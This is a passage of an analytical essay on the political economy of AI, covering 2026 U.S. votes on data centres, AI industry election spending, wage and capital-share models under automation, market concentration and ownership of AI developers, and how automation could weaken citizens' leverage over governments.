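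AI became an issue in the campaign mainly because of data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run models. Data centres need a lot of electricity and often a lot of water, and people can object to a building near their homes much more easily than to a model.

Local ballot measures give the clearest evidence, because people voted on data centres separately from parties and candidates. Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 measures, according to the final count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Reports of "more than 30" date from election night and the morning after, when Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* put the number already passed at 33. Longer lists include KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), which gives 44 of 45, and Ballotpedia's count for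 the whole year, 46 of 47, cited by Chen (2026) in *Election results 2026*. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects.

These votes were less drastic than some accounts suggest, such as Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which reported that outside Harwood, voters either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. According to National Law Review, many measures apply only to facilities above a certain size, such as 25 megawatts, or only for a short period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Other measures were severe. Kansas voters passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data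 Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In Ohio, voters in 11 municipalities passed outright bans, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

The communities that held these votes may have been unusually hostile to begin with, since residents had to care enough to put the question on the ballot. But national opinion is similar. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% were opposed, including majorities of both parties (76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans), which is rare in American politics.

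### Did AI decide the result?

The most quoted figure of the election comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% said crucial and 33% said major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation because the two networks have shared exit polling in past elections.

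In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about 9 in 10 called the cost of living a major factor, while only about a quarter called AI crucial, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Voters could call any number of issues a major factor. When an NBC poll in October asked for the single most important issue facing the country, just 3% chose data centres.

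Voters had many other reasons to vote against the Republicans. Prices had risen by 3.7% in a year, and voters blamed President Trump's tariffs and the war he had begun with Iran in February. More than half called government corruption crucial to their vote, according to Global News' *Here's how Trump and Republicans lost the U.S. midterms* (2026). Boston 25 News reported in *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) that about 4 in 10 said they wanted to express opposition to Trump. CBS News (2026) said the election was clearly a referendum on him. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms.

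The August survey report nevertheless links opposition to data centres with how people planned to vote. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican, and a link remained after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. This is suggestive, but people who had already decided to vote against Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them.

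Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), written by a supporter of data centres, argues that the two explanations overlap, because voters' main worry about data centres is that they raise electricity prices. The article also reports that Democrats who stressed data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which complicates the claim that the issue won Democrats the election. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres as well, so that the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Another possibility is that Democrats ran these advertisements mostly in places where they expected to struggle.

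Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers weaker evidence. It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication strongly supported AI. We can't conclude much from this without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats also strongly supported it.

The Republicans would have lost anyway, but AI probably made their defeat worse. It is unclear how many seats they lost because of it, and the local measures are much better evidence of what people think about data centres than the congressional results are.

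### The pause in Texas

Texas shows how voters can change policy before an election. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, declared in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew in 2026, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and that the state later shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only", promised a moratorium on construction, and won the election.

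Her victory is weak evidence of how much Texans cared about data centres, since both candidates had promised to restrict them and voters had other issues to consider. About 2 in 10 Texas voters said inflation had caused them severe hardship, and around three-quarters of this group backed the Democrat James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race. Abbott's change of mind is better evidence. Theories of the median voter predict that competing candidates will move towards what most voters want, and Abbott did so even though the president, from his own party, still championed data centres. But the permits issued during the pause show that a politician can adopt the popular position without doing much about it.

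### What the AI industry's money bought

Technology companies and their allies lost to the voters nearly everywhere, although an opposition group cited by Mother Jones says they outspent local campaigns against data centres by about 100 to 1. Not all the opponents were short of money, however. Newsweek put Democratic and allied spending on advertisements against data centres at $140 million.

The evidence from the elections for Congress is less clear. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers both industries' super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they act independently of the candidates. By the morning after the vote, their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result. They had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones.

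Much of that was cryptocurrency money. According to Truthout, a crypto group spent $55 million on one race, trying to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from winning back a Senate seat in Ohio. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

There were also AI groups on both sides. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has funding from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives their results:

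| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter regulation of AI | Stricter regulation of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

By this measure, the side that wanted lighter rules did better. But many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and would have won without it, and a few of its close contests went badly. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that a linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary there in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Since the group that spent less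 won, it is hard to say what the money achieved.

Elon Musk spent far more than either group. Estimates of his total range from $445 million to $474 million. Miller and colleagues put his spending in Texas alone at about $224 million, and Republicans lost nearly every statewide race there.

So money did not protect the industry where voters were paying attention. It may work better on matters few voters follow, such as the details of an AI law. A donation to a safe candidate does little to change who wins, but it may get that candidate to listen to the donor when Congress writes those details.

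### Limits on data centres, or a share of the gains?

Voters in 2026 mostly asked for protection from harm rather than a share of the profits. When respondents to the August survey explained in their own words why they opposed local data centres, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry.

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings represent voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods to AI. Wider polls show such unease, and two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. But people who think AI is harmful may prefer less of it to a dividend from it.

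The argument over tax breaks came closest to a debate about distribution. In Ohio, Brown accused the Republican senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies and billionaires. Husted had sponsored an unsuccessful bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Both the accusation and the bill were about who should bear the costs. CBS News reported that voters saw local tax revenue as one advantage of data centres, which suggests that some might accept them in return for a payment.

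Polls on sharing the gains are fewer and mostly older. In 2018 Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans about a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI, and 48% were in favour. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found 54% against paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month. Both polls predate ChatGPT, and opinion may have changed since, but neither found majority support for these payments, whereas large majorities now oppose data centres. Under the Meltzer-Richard model, demand for redistribution should grow if incomes become more unequal. At the time of the election, unemployment was 4.2% and most voters had not yet lost income to AI.

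Limits on data centres can also keep the benefits of AI from being shared widely. National Law Review advises investors that restrictions on new data centres reduce competition for existing ones, whose owners may be able to charge higher rents. A town that bans data centres protects its water supply and avoids the noise, but it earns nothing from AI and may make the owners of existing centres richer.

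The national result will not quickly become national law either, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. They can still hold hearings and demand documents, as several have promised, and governors and local councils can act on their own.

### China, where nobody can vote the government out

China is the main test of whether a government without competitive elections will share the gains from AI. Its leaders say they will. When Xi Jinping became head of the Communist Party in 2012, he described the people's wish for a better life as the party's goal, and in 2017 the party wrote people's "ever-growing needs for a better life" into its official account of China's main problem. The first premise of the optimistic argument is therefore close to official doctrine in China, although the party decides for itself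 what people need.

In 2021 Xi began a campaign for "common prosperity", meaning a fairer division of income. Two of the largest technology companies, Alibaba and Tencent, each committed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) to social causes while regulators were investigating the industry. Xi also warned against welfare that rewards laziness, so the policy was not a promise of equal incomes or a basic income.

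The AI Plus plan, which the government published in August 2025, applies the same thinking to AI. It calls for using AI in industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government, and aims for adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people and firms use AI, and a country could reach them without most people becoming better off.

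The evidence that China's government has delivered a better life is mixed. Official figures show that average disposable income more than doubled between 2012 and 2024, and that the ratio of city to rural incomes fell from 2.9 to 2.3. But the official measure of overall inequality has hardly changed since the mid-2010s. A planned trial of a wider property tax, which would have fallen mainly on richer households, stalled in 2022. The minimum state pension for people without a formal job, many of them farmers, was 143 yuan (about $20) a month in 2025. Most of the income gain came before modern AI, so it is evidence that the government can deliver growth, but little evidence about the effects of AI. There are small signs of protection for workers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025 as a model for others, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully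 dismiss an employee just because it had decided to replace his work with AI.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests why such a government might share. If the threat of unrest is constant, an elite has to keep making concessions, so people can believe its promises even without the vote. They point to imperial Germany, which had Europe's strongest socialist movement and introduced health insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889, while the emperor still chose the government. China's leaders worry about unrest. They do not allow independent trade unions, and they abandoned most of their Covid restrictions in December 2022, soon after protests in many cities, though the virus was already spreading despite the restrictions.

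Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested the effect of such pressure in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016). They sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to a plain request, and the share rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when the message mentioned that people might organise a protest or complain to higher officials. The researchers measured only whether officials replied, so the results don't show whether anyone would have received more money.

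## Why might income and ownership concentrate?

The voting example above rests on the assumption that all the gains from AI go to people at the top. A simple example shows how that could happen. An insurance office earns 100 a year and pays 60 in wages and 40 to its owners, ignoring other costs. It then rents an AI system for 10 that does half the work, and dismisses half its staff. Wages fall to 30, the AI company gets 10 and the owners get 60. But if rival insurers do the same and compete on price, the owners may have to pass most of their extra 20 on to customers.

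The dismissed staff may also find equally good jobs elsewhere, in which case the country is simply richer. For income to concentrate, machines have to lower the demand for labour across the economy, or a few companies have to avoid the competition that would force them to pass the savings on to customers. How much income concentrates then depends on how many people own those companies.

### The labour share when machines multiply

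Economists often study the division of income with the constant-elasticity production function. It relates a country's output, *Y*, to its capital, *K* (machines, buildings and software), and its labour, *L*:

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

The number *a* is the weight of capital in production, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, employers use about *s*% more machines per worker. (At *s* = 1 the formula becomes *Y* = *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*).)

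In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For capital this is *aK*^(*r* − 1) × *Y*^(1 − *r*), and for labour it is the same expression with 1 − *a* and *L*. Multiplying each by the amount in use and dividing one by the other gives the ratio of capital income to labour income:

*a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*).

Suppose capital receives 40% of income at first, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold.

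| *s* | Output | Capital share | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 times as high | 87% | 4.6 times as high |
| 1 | 6.3 times as high | 40% | 6.3 times as high |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as high | under 1% | 2.7 times as high |

When *s* is 0.5, extra machines soon become almost useless because there are too few people to run them, and the owners' total income falls by 97%. When *s* is 2, machines stay useful and their owners receive nearly all the income. Wages rise in all three rows because each worker has more equipment, though when *s* is 2 the owners gain far more than the workers.

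Most evidence puts *s* below 1. A 2019 review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, by Michael Knoblach and colleagues, put the long-run figure for the American economy between about 0.45 and 0.87. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) found similar values for American manufacturing using data on individual factories. A well-known exception is a 2014 study by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, which estimated about 1.25 from differences between countries. If *s* is below 1, owners' share of income falls as they add machines, which is why past investment has enriched workers.

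All these estimates come from machines that needed people to operate them, so they may say little about machines that can operate themselves.

### When machines can do every task

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied what happens to wages as machines approach that point. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), he and Donghyun Suh divide all work into tasks that machines learn to do in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can.

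For example, an economy might have 100 workers and machines that can do as much work as 300 people, but only in automated tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so more of one is a poor substitute for another (the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5).

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 171 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
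| 75% | 400 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 400 | 1 | 25% |

Automation raises wages until machines can do half the tasks, because the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. Beyond that point, workers crowd into too few tasks and the wage falls. Once machines can do 75% of tasks, people and machines do the same kinds of work, and a worker earns only as much as a machine with the same output. If owners then increased the number of machines to 9,900, the machines and 100 workers would produce 10,000, but the wage would still be 1, so workers would receive 1% of output.

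Korinek and Suh conclude that wages depend on how fast automation proceeds compared with the building of new machines. If there is no limit to how complex the tasks in human work can be, enough of them may remain unautomated for wages to rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start to fall well before then if automation outpaces investment. Scarce inputs such as land can make the fall worse. Because wages can rise before they fall, early wage growth is weak evidence about later wages.

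Nobody knows whether human work has such a limit. Some jobs, such as priest or judge, may also survive because people want a human to do them, even if a machine could do the work equally well.

### *Capital in the 22nd Century*

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025 by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, makes the most widely discussed argument that ownership will decide how income is distributed. It builds on the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality grows without end unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because the shortage of labour kept lowering the return on capital. They argue that this will stop once machines can do all the work, and that Piketty's claim will then hold.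 They don't predict when that will happen.

Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital, which is much more unequal than income is today. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly homes, and cheap houses don't contribute to making robots or chips.

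The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where full automation might lead, even if everybody saved at the same rate.

Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One saves 90% of its income and the other 50%, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 10% a year. After 30 years the thriftier family is more than eight times as rich. In the past a poor but talented person could catch up by working or starting a company, but in this economy machines do both.

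The rich can also buy investments that others cannot. Young companies often grow fastest while still private, when only founders, employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

They conclude that almost the only way to limit inequality would be a progressive tax on capital that all countries enforce together.

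### How far would the capital share rise?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts much of this but thinks it skips the most likely outcome. He points out that capital's share of income might rise from 30% to 70% and stop. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital must grow forever. Capital can grow forever only if investment stays profitable however many machines already exist. Each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value, plus the 3–5% a year that Albrecht thinks savers need before they will postpone spending.

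The production function above shows roughly how demanding that is. If *s* = 2 and the capital stock is initially worth three years of output, capital earns about 13% a year before depreciation. As capital accumulates, this return falls towards 5.3%, but never below it. If savers want a 4% return and machines lose 5% of their value each year, investors need 9% before depreciation. They stop adding capital once capital per worker reaches about five times its initial level, and the capital share settles at 59%.

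If AI doubles the productivity of the whole economy, the lowest possible return becomes 10.7%. That is more than investors need, so capital grows without limit and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. But rapid progress also makes last year's chips obsolete, as Albrecht stresses. If machines lose 15% of their value each year instead of 5%, investors need a 19% return, and capital's share stops rising at 56%. Labour's share is therefore very sensitive to these numbers, and economists can't yet measure any of them for an automated economy.

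Albrecht's reply is only partly reassuring for ordinary people. A capital share of 59% would already be far above Trammell and Patel's historical range of 20–40% for rich countries, and people without capital would depend on the remaining 41%. His argument also assumes that workers keep some advantage. If machines eventually do everything more cheaply than people, the conditions he calls extreme hold by definition.

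He also opposes the tax. If savers require a certain return after tax, a tax on capital leads them to invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. This objection is serious while people still work alongside machines, but much weaker in a fully automated economy, where wages are a tiny part of income and most people would live on transfers.

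The technology analyst Ben Thompson rejects the premises instead. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he hopes that people will go on creating valuable things for one another. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he doubts that AI could do everything while today's property laws survived, and notes that people found new kinds of valuable work after farming stopped employing most of them. His doubt about property is a good one, since a company's shares have value only while courts and police enforce the owner's claim. But if the rules of ownership broke down, the people or machines with the most force would probably decide who got what, and the result might not be more equal. The farming example is less helpful, because displaced farm workers moved to tasks that tractors could not do.

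### Will a few companies supply all the AI?

In the insurance office, the AI company received 10 for a system that saved 30 in wages. A monopolist could have charged almost 30, so who gains from automation depends partly on how many companies sell it.

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering each question costs 1 cent. A single company that answers 100 billion questions has an average cost of 2 cents. Two companies that split the market have an average cost of 3 cents, because both have paid for training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*,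 describe several parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. They also worry that a popular model collects more conversations to learn from, which makes it better and so more popular. A shortage of advanced chips also helps large companies, because they can order years ahead.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree. In their essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), which first circulated in November 2025, they argue that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. They compare a possible $1 billion for training GPT-5 with perhaps $5 billion for answering users' requests and more than $10 billion in revenue. A market of that size has room for several companies that each pay for their own training.

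Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for a little over $5 million. As they acknowledge, that figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training possible, but anyone can now use the published methods. Followers often give their models away, so the leaders can charge high prices only for what free models cannot yet do. In January 2025, OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text). GPT-5, a better model, cost $1.25 when it came out that August.

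They think users' data matters much less than it used to. Developers now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check and is trained to repeat what worked. Good problems and training environments are scarcer than user conversations. Customers also have different tastes, and many may pay for two models because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

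Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of a world economy six times as large as today's. Each company has $10 trillion in yearly revenue but, like a grocery chain, keeps only 1% as profit, or $100 billion. Their combined profits would be 0.06% of world output. Almost all the benefit would go to other people, and wealth might become more equal than it is now.

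Barnett (2026), a law professor and not the Barnett who runs Mechanize, also doubts the monopoly theory and sees little basis yet for antitrust action, because large technology companies compete with one another in every part of the industry. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* likewise reports that durable market power has been hard to find.

Faster research is one of several things that could still defeat the followers. Goldstein and Salib assume that followers stay about six months behind, but the same delay means a larger gap in capability as research speeds up. If the leader's models improve by one step a month, a follower six months behind is six steps behind. If AI systems take over the research and raise the pace to four steps a month, the same delay leaves the follower 24 steps behind. The leading companies are planning for this. In the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's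 reading of Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

Spending on computing has also grown. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on it in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and Mowshowitz puts its future commitments at roughly $800 billion. Much of this will pay for serving customers, so it isn't a fixed cost, but a newcomer without billions in revenue could not sign such contracts. Free models exist only because their developers choose to publish them, and they may stop.

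Profits so far fit neither the monopoly theory nor the grocery-store future. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, a margin of about 10% before some costs. The chip designer Nvidia keeps about 60% of its revenue as operating profit. Goldstein and Salib concede that the markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models, and that a monopolist in either market could take the gains that model developers lose by competing with each other.

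### Chips, factories, clouds and models

The market-share figures quoted for AI often measure different things. Many articles give Nvidia 80% or 90% of the market for AI chips, but this counts only chips that companies sell, not the ones Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied about 60% of the world's AI computing power. TSMC's 90% share refers to the most advanced chips. Its share of all contract chipmaking was about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

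The usual source for cloud computing is Synergy Research Group, which counts companies' spending on all rented computing, most of it unrelated to AI. The investment firm Menlo Ventures has estimated what businesses spend on access to language models. Anthropic, in which Menlo has a large stake, ranks first in that estimate.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia $194 billion, AMD $17 billion | Data-centre revenue in company accounts, financial years ending December 2025 or January 2026 |
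| Chip manufacture | TSMC 70% | Revenue of contract chipmakers, second quarter of 2025 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Spending on all cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2025 |
| AI models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | Business spending on language models, 2025 |

To measure concentration, regulators often add up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under guidelines adopted in 2023, American regulators consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Contract chipmaking scores at least 4,900, business spending on models about 2,800 and cloud computing about 1,400.

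By this measure the market for models is more concentrated than Goldstein and Salib suggest, but its leaders change quickly. Menlo's estimate of OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. By contrast, TSMC has led contract chipmaking for decades. A company can enter the market for models with a good team and a few billion dollars, but nobody can build a leading chip factory quickly. The most advanced factories also all need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes.

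### Who owns the leading developers?

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 gave the public its first detailed view of who owns a leading AI developer. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion, in the largest stock-market debut on record. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. The total was $119.5 billion, up from the $107 billion in press reports published before the banks used their right to buy extra shares. The price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including employees' options and similar rights.

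The shares in Anthropic's public offering amount to less than a tenth of the company. Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), and Amazon's stake would reach 23.8% if it converted all its loans into shares. Anthropic's seven founders together hold about an eighth. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

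Early investors did much better than the public could, as Trammell and Patel would expect. Amazon and Google could convert loans into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on the year they invested, and by the time of the sale those shares were worth roughly 40 or 16 times as much. On the first day of trading, the price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so an ordinary investor who bought at the opening had lost 13% of the investment by the close.

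The exclusion was only partial, since anybody could buy shares in Amazon or Google, but these were a weak substitute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about 5% of Amazon's market value, so a saver with $1,000 of Amazon shares indirectly owns about $50 of Anthropic.

Control of Anthropic is more concentrated than ownership. The founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and Amazon's and Google's shares carry none. To stop the company from considering only profit, a separate trust, meant to have five independent trustees, can appoint and remove most of the board. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A few people may use such power well, and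 outside shareholders might have pressed harder for profit, but the public elects neither the founders nor the trustees.

Most of the other leading developers also have a few people in charge. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with only about an eighth of its shares. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI.

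At OpenAI, by contrast, a charitable foundation held 26% of the company and the right to appoint its board after the October 2025 reorganisation. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reported at the time that Microsoft held 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank have since put in more money, so those percentages are probably lower now.

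Some of the same companies operate at several layers of the AI industry. Nvidia sells chips to Anthropic and owns shares in it. Google sells Anthropic chips and cloud computing, owns part of it and competes with it. Even if competition eliminates developers' profits, several of their shareholders will earn money from the chips and computing that developers have to buy.

### The gap between countries

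Competition between four American companies would do little for a country that has no such company of its own. The companies in the table above are all American except TSMC, which is Taiwanese. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed 40 of the notable AI models released in 2024 to American institutions, 15 to Chinese institutions and 3 to European ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified was in the United States and 15% in China, though its list covered only a small part of the world total. Researchers at Oxford University found, also in 2025, that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

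For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. They had many workers with few machines, so imported equipment and know-how raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel, following Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, argue that full automation would end this catch-up. If machines can do all the work, cheap labour no longer attracts investment, and each country's income stays roughly proportional to the capital it already owns. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American companies are building data centres. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them.

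Call centres show what could happen much sooner. The Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres and other office work for foreign clients, which employ about 1.8 million people. Suppose an American bank pays a Manila call centre 100 and then replaces it with an AI service that costs 20. The bank and its customers gain 80, an American AI company receives 20, and the Philippines loses 100 in export income, along with the taxes on it. The Philippine government can't tax the new service either, because the seller and the buyer are both abroad. Americans could in principle vote to share the gains among themselves, but Filipinos can't vote in American elections.

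Taxing profits across borders is hard even for rich countries. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main cross-border charges. Automation could make taxes easier to escape by raising the return on capital. An investor who dislikes a new tax can put all new investment into another country, and Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a 5% return, but after only a year at a 100% return.

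Cheap or free models, by contrast, help spread AI's benefits. A clinic in Kenya can download an open-weight model without owning any part of the company that made it, and the clinic gains whenever AI prices fall. Such access is probably the best hope for countries without AI companies, as long as their people can still sell their own work. If AI automated all work, people there would have little income to spend, however cheap AI became, unless they owned some of the capital or richer countries shared the proceeds.

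## Could citizens lose the leverage that makes governments share?

If machines did most of the work, people without capital would need a government willing to give them part of the income. In the Meltzer-Richard model they get it by voting, but this depends on governments doing what the majority votes for. People may keep voting for a better life when they can no longer make rulers and owners provide it.

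### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Rulers have always needed large numbers of people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that this need led states to build schools and extend political rights. Workers keep the economy going and can strike. Taxpayers fund the state, and most pay without being forced. Soldiers and police can refuse orders. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. But refusal doesn't always work. In Beijing in 1989, one general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but other commanders obeyed.

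The need for soldiers has also helped people win the vote. Britain extended it to almost all men in 1918, after millions had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam.

AI could do the work of all three groups. Machines would produce the goods, their owners would pay the taxes, and automated weapons and surveillance would replace soldiers and police. To see how this might change a government's choices, suppose protesters demand payments that would cost the government 20 a year. They can halve the revenue that depends on ordinary people by striking and refusing to pay taxes.

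| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Part that depends on ordinary people's work | 80 | 12 |
| Cost of refusing the demand | 40 | 6 |
| Cost of meeting the demand | 20 | 20 |

Before AI, refusing to make the payments costs the government more than agreeing to them, but afterwards it costs less. The payments also fall from 20% of its revenue to less than 7%, so a government with even a little goodwill could easily afford them. Automation makes it easier both to share and to refuse, and people would have to rely on their rulers' goodwill.

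Losing one kind of leverage may do little harm. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973 and remained a democracy, but it still needed people's work and taxes. No modern state has managed without soldiers, workers and taxpayers all at the same time. States that rely on oil revenue have come closest.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this comparison. They think governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. For example, states build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and companies offer generous pay because skilled employees could leave. Once AI can do the work, they argue, spending on people no longer brings a return.

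This is called the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that can get its money from oil or minerals has less reason to make its citizens productive. Similarly, a state that got its money from AI would no longer have a financial reason to pay for schools, though parents might still want human teachers after AI can teach.

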